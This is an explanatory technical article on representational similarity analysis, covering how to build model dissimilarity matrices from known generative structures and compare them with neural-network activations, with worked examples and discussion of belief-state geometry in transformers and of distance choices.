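# Using representational similarity analysis to relate a neural network's activations to a known generative structure

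## What representational similarity analysis compares

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems that respond to the same set of inputs. The analyst measures how far apart each system places every pair of inputs, then measures how well the two sets of distances agree. Neuroscientists developed RSA to relate brain recordings to computational models, and machine-learning researchers now use it on artificial neural networks. For example, they use it to check a trained network against the process that generated its data. If researchers write a program to produce synthetic training data, they know which inputs the program makes alike, and RSA measures how closely the network's internal arrangement of those inputs matches the program's.

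### Activations, factors and conditions

An artificial neural network computes its output in a series of layers, each with many simple units. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give the equation for a middle layer of the most basic design:

$$r^{(l)} = f\left(W^{(l)} r^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $r^{(l)}$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, with one value per unit. The layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of connection weights $W$, adds a bias $b$ to each unit, and applies a function $f$, which is usually nonlinear. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

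A layer of 512 units turns each input into 512 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and produces one such point for every token at every layer, so an analyst has to state which layer and token position the activations come from.

The other side of the comparison is the process that made the data. A generative factor is a variable in that process whose value the analyst knows for every input. Suppose a program draws coloured shapes, picking one of two colours (red or blue) and one of four shapes (circle, square, triangle or star) for each drawing. Colour and shape are the generative factors. Each combination of their values, such as red circle, is a condition, so there are eight conditions. Several inputs can belong to one condition. If the program also varies the position of the shape at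 random, there are many different red circles, and the analyst can either keep them separate or average their activations.

### Why the comparison goes through distances

Two systems generally cannot be compared by subtracting activations unit by unit, because their units do not correspond. If one layer has 512 units and another has 768, the units cannot be paired one to one. Even in layers of the same size, unit 17 may play a different role after each training run, because training starts from random weights. The units of a layer can also be renumbered, with the weights reordered to match, without changing the network's output. The mismatch is worse when the second system is a generative process, because its description may not involve units. In the example, a colour and a shape fully describe a red circle, and neither is a unit.

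One way to compare two systems is to fit a mapping from the units of one to those of the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, note that this can be difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data. Comparing distances avoids the mapping, because the analyst can match up pairs of conditions, which are the same in both systems even when the units differ. For example, the distance between the red circle and the blue circle is a single number whether it comes from a layer of 512 units, a layer of 768, or any hypothesis about which drawings should be alike.

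### The three steps

**Distances within each system.** Let $x_i$ be the vector of activations for condition $i$. A common choice is the squared Euclidean distance, which sums the squared differences over all units $k$:

$$D_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = \sum_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2$$

The table of these values for all pairs is a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the most basic RDM as square and symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, where each condition is compared with itself. The activation RDM comes from the network. A model RDM has the same rows and columns, but its entries $M_{ij}$ come from a hypothesis. A simple model RDM for the coloured shapes counts the factors on which two conditions differ, so the entry is 1 for a red circle and a blue circle, and 2 for a red circle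 and a blue star.

Each table is symmetric, so every distance appears twice, and the diagonal holds no information. The analyst therefore keeps only the entries above the diagonal, which number $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ conditions, or 28 for eight conditions.

**Agreement between the two lists.** With a Pearson correlation, where $\bar D$ and $\bar M$ are the means of the two lists, the RSA score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(D_{ij}-\bar D)(M_{ij}-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(D_{ij}-\bar D)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(M_{ij}-\bar M)^2}}$$

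Other measures of agreement include rank correlations and cosine similarity, which is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses cosine similarity.

A small calculation shows what the formula does. An imaginary network represents colour along one direction of its activation space and four shapes in directions at right angles to it, with all four shapes equally far from one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two conditions is the squared colour distance plus the squared shape distance. A second network has the same layout but with distances along the colour direction tripled, and a third has distances along the shape directions tripled instead.

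| The pair differs in | Number of pairs | Predicted distance | Equal strength | Colour stretched | Shape stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour only | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| shape only | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| both | 12 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| **RSA score** | | | **1.00** | **0.80** | **0.49** |

All three networks keep colour and shape perfectly separate, but their scores range from 0.49 to 1.00. The two stretched networks score differently because the design has twelve pairs that differ only in shape and four that differ only in colour. The analyst has to exclude the diagonal, because correlating the whole square tables would include eight zeros that both tables share by definition, and this would raise the last network's score from 0.49 to 0.75.

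Many papers use a table of similarities in place of distances, and call it a representational similarity matrix (RSM). One kind of similarity deserves a definition of its own. The Gram matrix holds the inner products of the activation vectors, $G_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$, and the squared distances follow from it directly:

$$D_{ij} = G_{ii} + G_{jj} - 2G_{ij}$$

The squared distances $D$ also determine the Gram matrix $G$ if the data are centred, meaning that the analyst has subtracted the average activation vector from every condition. In that case, $G = -\tfrac{1}{2}HDH$, where $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ removes row and column means. The centred Gram matrix and the table of squared distances therefore describe the same geometry.

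### From psychology to artificial networks

The idea of comparing relations rather than things comes from psychology. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this a second-order isomorphism, which *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* describes as a correspondence that concerns "relations among relations". The rival view is a first-order isomorphism, in which each representation individually resembles its object. *Renewing the respect for similarity* rejects that view because it only postpones the problem, since something would still have to recognise a little square in the head.

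Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini turned the idea into a procedure for analysing data in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They wanted to connect three branches of neuroscience (brain recording, behavioural measurement and computational modelling), but had no way to match the units of a model to the channels of a recording. They proposed comparing RDMs instead. They demonstrated the method with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of people looking at objects, relating activity in early visual cortex and the fusiform face area to computational models that ranged from simple to complex. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Kriegeskorte and coworkers also used the method to compare species. They applied it to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, using fMRI data from humans and single-neuron recordings from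 monkeys, who had seen images of animate and inanimate objects. No one could match a monkey's neuron to a patch of human brain tissue in a scanner image, but the researchers could compare the two RDMs because they had the same rows and columns.

Researchers first used artificial networks in this work as hypotheses about the brain, which they compared with brain data. Nili and colleagues list a hidden layer of a neural network as one possible source of a model RDM, alongside behavioural judgements and conceptual predictions. When researchers study a trained network for its own sake, its activations are the data, and the hypothesis has to come from another source.

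### Two networks, or one network and a known structure

Researchers who study artificial networks often use RSA to compare one network with another. Both tables are then measurements, and a high score means that the two networks arrange the inputs alike. The score does not identify which properties of the inputs the arrangement follows, and it is not a reliable guide to whether the networks compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines this second problem in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. In these networks, many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some families of solutions leave the internal geometry largely free. Correlations involving these solutions fluctuated unpredictably as the weights took a random walk, both within a function and across functions. Correlations stayed constant between solutions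 whose constraints force a unique similarity matrix. Even among these, two kinds of constraint produced different matrices, so networks computing the same function under different constraints did not match perfectly.

To compare a network with a known structure, the analyst builds one of the two tables from that structure before looking at any activations. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) calls this hypothesis-driven RSA. The researcher translates a theoretical account into an RDM and correlates it with the data, so the score measures agreement with a property the researcher has named. In an older example from vision research, a table that separates animate from inanimate objects can help determine whether visual cortex encodes that distinction. The 2025 paper applies the method to the vectors that a language model assigns to the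 words in its vocabulary, and tracks their agreement with linguistic features during training.

Some studies combine the two uses. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compares networks trained with different reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward. It builds a table of similarities, typically cosine similarities, between task states. It then looks at the pairs of states that are equivalent under a symmetry of the task, so the comparison between algorithms uses a structure the researchers knew beforehand.

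The hypothesis-driven use is best suited to inputs from a generative process with recorded factors, because the analyst does not have to guess what the inputs have in common. The colours and shapes of the drawings are known, so the analyst can test whether the network organises its activations by them. The result from linear networks is still a reason for care, because when a task does not fix the geometry, two networks that perform it equally well may score differently against the same model RDM.

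### What the score leaves out and what it retains

With Euclidean distances, three changes to the activations make no difference to the score. Rotating the whole cloud of points leaves every distance as it was, since $\lVert Qx_i - Qx_j \rVert = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$ for any rotation or reflection $Q$. Renumbering the units is a special case of this. Adding the same vector to every activation changes nothing either, because it cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying all activations by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies every squared distance by $\alpha^2$, and the correlation divides that factor out again. (Other distances behave differently. The cosine similarity of two activation vectors, for one, does change when the whole cloud moves away from the origin.)

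Adding the same constant to every distance also leaves a correlation unchanged, which matters when a representation is noisy. *Discovering alternative solutions* considers a representation with many added dimensions that contain only random noise, and finds that the noise adds nearly the same amount to the squared distance of every pair. The Pearson correlation between two RDMs removes such a constant, but their cosine similarity does not.

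RSA preserves the pattern of relative distances, and with it the strength of each factor relative to the others. The three networks in the table above show how this differs from decoding, in which the analyst trains a classifier to read a property off the activations. A linear classifier would recover both colour and shape without error from all three networks, but RSA distinguishes them because it depends on how much of the total spread each factor takes up.

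Brain recordings provide real examples of this. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a study of colour vision in which the fMRI patterns in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, clustered by colour tightly enough for a classifier to tell colours apart. The distances between clusters followed the perceived similarities between colours in V4, a later area, but not in V1. They also report recordings from macaque areas that respond to faces, in an experiment that crossed the identity of the face with the angle of view. The patterns grouped by view in the middle areas, while in the anterior area each identity produced similar patterns across views. A table of distances shows such differences between areas, which a pair of successful classifiers might not.

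*Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that the full table of distances also contains everything a linear classifier could use. A linear readout multiplies each activation vector by a list of weights $w$. Any part of $w$ at right angles to all the activation vectors contributes nothing, so we can write $w$ as a weighted sum of those vectors, with coefficients $a$. The outputs for the $n$ conditions are then $Ga$, where $G$ is the Gram matrix, so $G$ is enough to work out every set of outputs that a linear readout could produce. The RSA score is a single number and keeps far less information than the table, which is one reason to look at the RDM as well as the correlation.

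Some changes to a network's activations alter the RSA score but not the network's behaviour. For example, if one layer stretches its colour direction threefold, the next layer can shrink its weights on that direction to compensate. The output stays exactly the same, but the RSA score falls from 1.00 to 0.80. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, identify a less obvious cause of this mismatch. When the inputs have a symmetry, many representations are functionally equivalent without being rotations of one another, and their similarity matrices can differ. Their geometries range from disentangled codes to maximally mixed ones. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce sparse codes that drift, which makes the similarity matrix drift too. They find these effects in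 networks trained on image data, where the symmetry is only latent. Colours crossed with shapes make a highly symmetric set of inputs, since swapping red with blue or permuting the four shapes gives the same eight conditions.

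## Writing the generative structure as a matrix of predicted distances

A model RDM contains a predicted distance for every pair of conditions, which the analyst derives from the generative process. The right formula depends on the variables in that process, for example whether they are ordered, like size, or unordered, like colour, and whether they include hidden states that are not in the network's input.

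### Categorical factors

If the values of a factor are simply different from one another, as colours are, two conditions either match on it or do not. The simple model RDM from the previous section counts the mismatches:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_f \mathbf{1}[f_i \neq f_j]$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of factor $f$ in condition $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum gives every factor equal weight, which is an assumption.

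Of the 28 pairs of coloured shapes, 12 share only their colour, 4 share only their shape and 12 share neither.

An analyst who prefers similarities can count matches instead, which gives the shared-factor matrix. With the conditions in the order circle, square, triangle, star, first in red and then in blue, it is

$$S = \left(\begin{array}{cccc|cccc}
2&1&1&1&1&0&0&0\\
1&2&1&1&0&1&0&0\\
1&1&2&1&0&0&1&0\\
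1&1&1&2&0&0&0&1\\ \hline
1&0&0&0&2&1&1&1\\
0&1&0&0&1&2&1&1\\
0&0&1&0&1&1&2&1\\
0&0&0&1&1&1&1&2
\end{array}\right)$$

The model RDM is $M_{ij} = 2 - S_{ij}$. The analyst should compare $S$ with similarities between activations and $M$ with distances between them, because comparing a similarity matrix with a distance matrix reverses the sign of the score.

This model RDM also predicts a factored geometry, in which each factor has its own orthogonal subspace. We can describe each condition by six numbers, one for each colour and one for each shape, with a 1 for the values it has and a 0 for the others. A red circle becomes $(1,0,1,0,0,0)$. The inner product of two such lists is the number of values they share, so $S$ is their Gram matrix, and the squared distance between them is $2M_{ij}$. The colour and shape subspaces are orthogonal because colour uses the first two coordinates and shape uses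 the other four.

A joint geometry predicts different distances. In the extreme case, the network represents each of the eight combinations with a vector of the same length, at right angles to all the others, so all 28 distances are equal. The analyst cannot test this prediction with a correlation, because a correlation is undefined when one of the two lists is constant, and has to look at the spread of the measured distances instead.

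### Ordered values, cycles and trees

Counting mismatches loses information when the values have an order. Suppose the program also draws each shape small, medium or large, and we number the sizes $s = 1, 2, 3$. The mismatch rule puts all three sizes equally far apart, while

$$M_{ij} = |s_i - s_j|$$

gives 1 for small and medium but 2 for small and large. If the activation RDM contains squared Euclidean distances, the prediction should be squared as well, because three evenly spaced points on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. A rank correlation ignores this choice when size is the only factor. It does not ignore it once the analyst adds colour and shape. With absolute differences, a pair that differs only by two steps of size ties with a pair that differs in both colour and shape, but with squared differences it is further apart.

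For a variable that runs in a circle with $n$ positions, the distance is the shorter way round:

$$M_{ij} = \min\left(|s_i - s_j|,\; n - |s_i - s_j|\right)$$

The days of the week form a cycle, so if Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, they are one step apart instead of six. A network might place the days on a circle. If its radius is 1, the squared straight-line distance between days $s_i$ and $s_j$ is $2 - 2\cos(2\pi(s_i - s_j)/n)$, where $n = 7$. Days that are one, two and three steps apart have squared distances of 0.75, 2.45 and 3.80.

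Some processes make choices in stages, and these form a tree. A program might first choose between animals and vehicles, then choose a dog or a cat, or a car or a bus. The predicted distance is the path length, meaning the number of branches on the shortest route between two items:

$$M_{ij} = \text{number of edges on the shortest path from } i \text{ to } j$$

In the tree, a dog and a cat are two edges apart, and a dog and a car are four. These path lengths can be represented exactly as squared Euclidean distances. If each edge is assigned a unit vector orthogonal to all the others, and each item is placed at the sum of the vectors along its path from the root, the squared distance between two items equals the path length between them. Shortest path lengths can also be used for graphs with loops, although for some of these graphs no arrangement of points has squared distances equal to the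 path lengths.

Sentences also have trees, and researchers first applied RSA to linguistic structure in networks by comparing them. In *Correlating Neural and Symbolic Representations of Language*, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi (2019) needed distances between whole syntax trees, so they used a tree kernel, which measures how many fragments two trees share. They first tried the method on an artificial language of arithmetic expressions, whose syntax and meaning they knew, and then on English sentences.

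### Rival matrices

A network can score well against a model RDM without representing the structure the analyst had in mind. Training pushes a network to separate inputs that need different outputs, and inputs that look alike tend to produce similar activations from the first layer onwards. Either effect may produce distances that resemble those predicted from the generative structure. The analyst therefore needs a model RDM for each alternative explanation, built as carefully as the main one.

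Suppose we train a network to name the colour of each drawing. The label matrix has a 1 for pairs with the same correct answer and a 0 for the others:

$$L = \left(\begin{array}{cccc|cccc}
1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0\\
1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0\\
1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0\\
1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0\\ \hline
0&0&0&0&1&1&1&1\\
0&0&0&0&1&1&1&1\\
0&0&0&0&1&1&1&1\\
0&0&0&0&1&1&1&1
\end{array}\right)$$

This matrix correlates at 0.75 with the shared-factor matrix over the 28 pairs, so a network that keeps the colour and discards the shape would score 0.75 for shared factors. The network in the previous section, which represented both factors but stretched the shape directions, scored only 0.49. An analyst who did not also compare the network with the label matrix could easily take 0.75 as evidence that it represents both factors.

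The overlap depends on the task. The table compares three tasks. The last has a mixed rule, under which the correct answer is "yes" for red circles, red squares, blue triangles and blue stars, and "no" for the rest.

| The pair shares | Number of pairs | Shared-factor entry | Same label, naming colour | Same label, naming shape | Same label, mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour only | 12 | 1 | 12 pairs | none | 4 pairs |
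| shape only | 4 | 1 | none | 4 pairs | none |
| neither | 12 | 0 | none | none | 8 pairs |
| **Correlation with shared-factor matrix** | | | **0.75** | **0.35** | **−0.42** |

Under the mixed rule, the network needs both colour and shape to find the answer, but if it grouped the inputs by answer, it would get a negative score for shared factors. This task therefore separates the two hypotheses much better. The analyst should calculate these correlations before training anything, because no activations can distinguish two model matrices that are nearly identical on the chosen inputs.

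Surface form also needs its own matrix. For images, this can be the distance between the raw pixels. For text, it might be the number of words or tokens that two inputs share, or the difference in their lengths. If the program describes the drawings in two words, such as "red circle" and "red square", counting shared words gives the same matrix as counting shared factors. A network that represented only which words were present would therefore get a perfect score.

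Michael Lepori and R. Thomas McCoy (2020) used this kind of comparison in an early study of BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. In *Picking BERT's Brain*, they asked whether a verb's vector reflects its subject and whether a pronoun's vector reflects the noun it refers to. BERT's vectors followed each of these relations more closely than they followed control relations that matter less to the grammar.

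### States that a symmetry makes equivalent

In some processes, the natural hypothesis is that certain states are interchangeable. The model RDM then has only two values:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a symmetry of the process takes } i \text{ to } j\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* gives a small example from reinforcement learning. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of four squares, and receives a reward for reaching the square $(1,1)$. If we swap the two coordinates of every square, and also swap up with right and down with left, we get the same task back. Moving up from $(0,1)$ reaches the goal, and so does moving right from $(1,0)$. In general, a symmetry $g$ of states $s$ and actions $a$ has to preserve the transition probabilities and the rewards:

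$$P(s, a, s') = P(g s,\, g a,\, g s'), \qquad r(s,a) = r(g s,\, g a)$$

In the small grid, this makes $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ equivalent, so the predicted distance is 0 for that pair and 1 for the other five. A stricter criterion called bisimulation requires equivalent states to respond alike to the same action. No two squares meet it here, because moving up reaches the goal from $(0,1)$ but not from $(1,0)$.

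The rival hypothesis is that the network groups states by their best action, since it has to produce that action. The two hypotheses predict different distances between the equivalent squares in the small grid, because the best move is up from one and right from the other.

The researchers tested both hypotheses on a labyrinth with six successive two-way choices, which other scientists had used to study navigation in mice. They trained two networks with the same architecture up to the output layers, one with DQN, which learns how much future reward each action will bring, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the choice of action directly. Both networks solved the maze. The researchers subtracted the mean activation before computing cosine similarities between states. They then compared the average similarity over the pairs of states that each hypothesis treats as equivalent with the average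 over all pairs, rather than correlating the similarities with a model RDM. In the DQN network, states equivalent under the symmetry had similar activations, but states with the same best action did not. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern.

Comparing averages is closely related to correlating with a two-valued matrix. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs are equivalent, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarities over all pairs, then the correlation with a matrix that has 1 for equivalent pairs and 0 for others is

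$$r = \frac{\bar s_{\text{equivalent}} - \bar s_{\text{all}}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

In the labyrinth, 2.4% of pairs were equivalent under the symmetry and 30% shared a best action. If both groups were one standard deviation more similar than average, the correlation would be 0.16 for the symmetry and 0.65 for the action. This difference would arise only because the symmetry applies to fewer pairs, so the average similarities are easier to compare here.

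The two groupings also overlap. Of the pairs equivalent under the symmetry, 62% share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are equivalent under the symmetry. The DQN network's slight similarity between states with the same best action may therefore be a by-product of the symmetry, but the symmetry cannot explain the PPO network's grouping by action.

DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently, which could have caused the result. To check this, the researchers trained a third algorithm, SARSA(n), on a smaller maze. It learns values like DQN, but from its current behaviour like PPO. Its activations followed the symmetry, which suggests that the learning objective matters more than the source of the data. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In the video game Pong, the researchers could not work out all the symmetries, so they used mirror images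 of the screen. DQN's activations were only slightly more similar for mirrored states than for random ones. DQN also tended to benefit more than PPO from training on one Atari game before another, although the researchers treat the link with symmetry as a correlation.

A test on the large language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct shows the value of including depth as another rival predictor. The researchers described a small maze in the prompt and recorded the activations for each starting position. States that are equivalent under the maze's symmetry might have similar activations just because they are equally deep, so the researchers also averaged the similarity over all pairs at the same depth. States with the same best action had similar activations whether the prompt drew the maze as a tree or listed its connections. Symmetric states were more similar than the same-depth average only when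 the prompt drew the tree.

### Hidden processes and belief states

A hidden Markov process moves between a set of hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. A network that learns to predict the tokens never sees the states, and the same tokens can often come from different states. The network's inputs do determine a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after a new token $x$ it becomes

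$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one state to another, and dividing by $\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$ makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The predicted distance between two contexts is the distance between their belief states:

$$M_{ij} = \lVert \eta_i - \eta_j \rVert^2$$

The predicted geometry describes inference and can look very different from the generating process. Simplex (2025), the research organisation behind much of this work, stresses that neither the token sequences nor the generating process gives this geometry directly.

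The Zero-One-Random process shows how belief states differ from predictions of the next token. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. We call the hidden states $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$ after the token that comes next. Before any tokens appear, the belief state is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. After a 1 followed by a 0, it is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. After a 0 followed by a 1, it is $(0,0,1)$, because the random bit must come next. In all three cases, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

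| Two contexts | Squared distance between belief states | Distance between next-token predictions |
|---|---|---|
| no tokens; 1, 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| no tokens; 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1, 0; 0, 1 | 1.50 | 0 |

A network that discarded the differences between these contexts would lack information it needs to predict later tokens. After 0 and 1, the token after next is certain to be 0, whereas after 1 and 0 it is 1 with probability 0.75.

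In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks keep such distinctions. They trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov processes and examined the residual stream, the vector of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. One process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

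The rival matrix therefore contained distances between the correct next-token probabilities. For RRXOR, distances between belief states explained the distances between the network's representations much better ($R^2 = 0.95$) than these did ($R^2 = 0.31$). The representations combined activations from all layers, because the belief states could not be found in the final layer alone. For another process, Mess3, both kinds of distance matched those between the network's representations, so the comparison could not separate the two hypotheses.

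These figures do not appear to come from RSA on raw activations. Shai and colleagues first fitted a linear regression from the activation vector $a$ to the correct belief state $b$,

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

choosing $W$ and $c$ to minimise the squared error. They describe the points they compared as "belief state representations in the transformer", which suggests positions after this fitted map, although the wording leaves some doubt. If the distances do come after the map, the $R^2$ of 0.95 adds little to the regression. A good fit puts each point near its belief state, so the distances between points have to match as well. The figure of 0.31 would then mostly describe the RRXOR process, since anyone can compare its belief states with its next-token probabilities without training a network.

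The fitted map also makes the analysis a form of decoding. It can rescale some directions of the activation space and ignore the rest, so a good result shows that the belief state is linearly readable, but not that it accounts for most of the distances between the raw activations. The three imaginary networks in the previous section would all score 1.00 after a regression onto colour and shape, because the regression would undo the stretching. A good fit is still not guaranteed. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs in the Mess3 data, the regression mapped every input to the centre.

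Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, are explicit about the order of the steps. They fit the regression, use it to predict a belief state for every context, and then calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of predictions:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat\eta_i \cdot \hat\eta_j}{\lVert\hat\eta_i\rVert\,\lVert\hat\eta_j\rVert}$$

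They compare these values with the cosine similarities between the true belief states, leaving out the diagonal. Their processes include Mess3 and two others that no finite-state hidden Markov process can produce. These two have compact descriptions in the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalisation of it, and their belief states are vectors that need not be lists of probabilities. $R^2$ was between 0.99 and 1.00 for both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time.

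As with the RRXOR distances, a regression that fits well almost guarantees a high figure, so comparing it with the figure for an alternative model is more informative. Riechers and colleagues repeated the procedure with belief states from an approximation that uses only the last three tokens. They chose three because this gives 64 states for one of the processes, the same as the width of the networks' layers. The $R^2$ for the approximation ranged from 0.36 to 0.88. Networks with random weights also fitted the true belief states poorly, so training produced the match.

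Comparing belief states with raw activations is also difficult because the geometry of belief states is unique only up to a linear transformation, as Riechers and colleagues point out, and such a transformation can change the distances. In the Zero-One-Random process, the three belief states that are certain of $S_0$, $S_1$ or $S_R$ are all separated by squared distances of 2. Since the three probabilities in each belief state sum to 1, we could describe it by the first two alone. The squared distance between the states certain of $S_0$ and $S_1$ would still be 2, but the squared distance from each of them to the state certain of $S_R$ would fall to 1. A regression fits either description equally well, but an RSA score on raw activations may differ between them. The analyst should therefore report which description the model RDM uses and check whether the result holds under another.

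## Measuring distances between activations and computing the score

Once the analyst has a model RDM, they still have to choose how to prepare the activations, how to measure the distances between them, and how to compare the two matrices. These choices can change the result a great deal. In the worked example below, the same activations and prediction give scores from 0.53 to 0.94, depending on the measure.

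### Centring and scaling the units

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of comparison methods, notes that scaling every vector to length 1 changes Euclidean distances but not cosines. Centring a unit means subtracting its mean over all conditions. This leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but alters cosines, so analysts usually need it only when they use cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a unit with an extreme mean in XLNet, a 2019 language model. Its average activation was 180, while the other 767 units in the final layer averaged close to 0. With an offset that large, almost any two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

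Standardising also divides each unit by its standard deviation, to stop a few units with very high variance from dominating the distances. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single unit from XLNet's final layer, the new cosine similarities between tokens explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance. Yet setting the dominant units to zero hardly changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2, so the similarities mostly reflected activity with little influence on the output. Subtracting the mean did not solve the problem in the final layers of these two models, but standardising brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity.

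Newer models vary in how much a few dimensions dominate. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, and between 1% and 17% in individual models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no higher than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the models with very large activations, one or two directions could account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers.

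The coloured shapes example shows how much one unit can lower the score. Suppose a network has one unit for colour and one for each of the four shapes, with both factors equally strong, so it scores 1.00 against the mismatch count. We then add a unit with an activation of 3 for the red circle and 0 for everything else. This adds 9 to the squared distance of all seven pairs that include the red circle.

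| RSA score (Pearson, squared distances) | Without the extra unit | With the extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Standardised units | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Standardising helps when the extra unit is present, but it lowers the score of the network without that unit. It gives every unit the same variance, and this network has four units for shape and one for colour, so shape now counts for more. The score after standardising depends on how the network divides each factor among its units, so rotating the activations can change it, even though rotation doesn't change the raw distances.

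High-variance units may also have a function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces such units in the last layer of many language models to a tendency to predict frequent words. The analyst should therefore first check each unit's share of the variance and, if a few units dominate, report the score both with and without standardising the units.

### Choosing a distance

**Squared Euclidean distance** suits a prediction that adds up over factors. Suppose a network represents colour and shape in orthogonal subspaces, so that each activation vector is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, $x_i = c_i + s_i$. If $\Delta c = c_i - c_j$ and $\Delta s = s_i - s_j$, then

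$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta c \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta s \rVert^2 + 2\,\Delta c \cdot \Delta s$$

The last term is zero because the subspaces are orthogonal, so the squared distances add.

**Unsquared Euclidean distance** is the square root of this sum, which is smaller than $\lVert \Delta c \rVert + \lVert \Delta s \rVert$ unless one of the two is zero. If two conditions are 3 apart in colour and 4 apart in shape, their squared distance is $9 + 16 = 25$, but their unsquared distance is 5, not 7. Taking the square root can have little effect on the score. With three binary factors of equal strength, squared distances are proportional to the mismatch count (1, 2 or 3). Unsquared distances are proportional to 1, 1.41 and 1.73, which still correlate with the count at 0.996. Squared distances let the analyst fit a weight for each factor by simple addition, as the next section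 explains, but they give large distances, including those from outlying units, even more influence.

**Cosine distance** is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It ignores the vectors' lengths, which is reasonable if length only reflects how strongly the whole layer responds. It is misleading when length encodes a generative factor. For example, if a network represented small, medium and large drawings as one, two and three times the same vector, the cosine distance between any two of them would be 0.

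**Correlation distance** is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors, calculated over units. It equals the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's own mean over units, which is different from centring each unit over conditions. Adding the same amount to every unit's activation in a vector therefore doesn't change the distance. Correlation distance also exaggerates differences between weak responses, since two vectors near the origin can be very close together but uncorrelated, which gives them a distance of 1.

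**Mahalanobis distance** measures the separation between conditions relative to the noise:

$$D_{ij} = (x_i - x_j)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x_i - x_j)$$

This is the squared form, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise across units. In a network, the noise could be the variation among inputs that belong to the same condition, such as red circles in different positions. A direction in which red circles vary a lot then contributes less to the distance, so the distance reflects how reliably a linear classifier could tell two conditions apart. $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate because it has 131,328 separate values for a layer of 512 units.

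Estimating $\Sigma$ from the condition means instead is a mistake, because it would give every direction the same variance. If the eight points span seven dimensions, as they generally do in a large layer, all 28 distances would then be equal whatever the network represents. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove more generally, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same result for all representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. They also argue that the relative scale of directions is worth keeping, because networks trained from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions.

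*A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity* (2026) takes the view that no single distance is best for every purpose. But squared Euclidean distance has a clear advantage when the prediction counts mismatches, because it adds up in the same way.

### One set of activations, several scores

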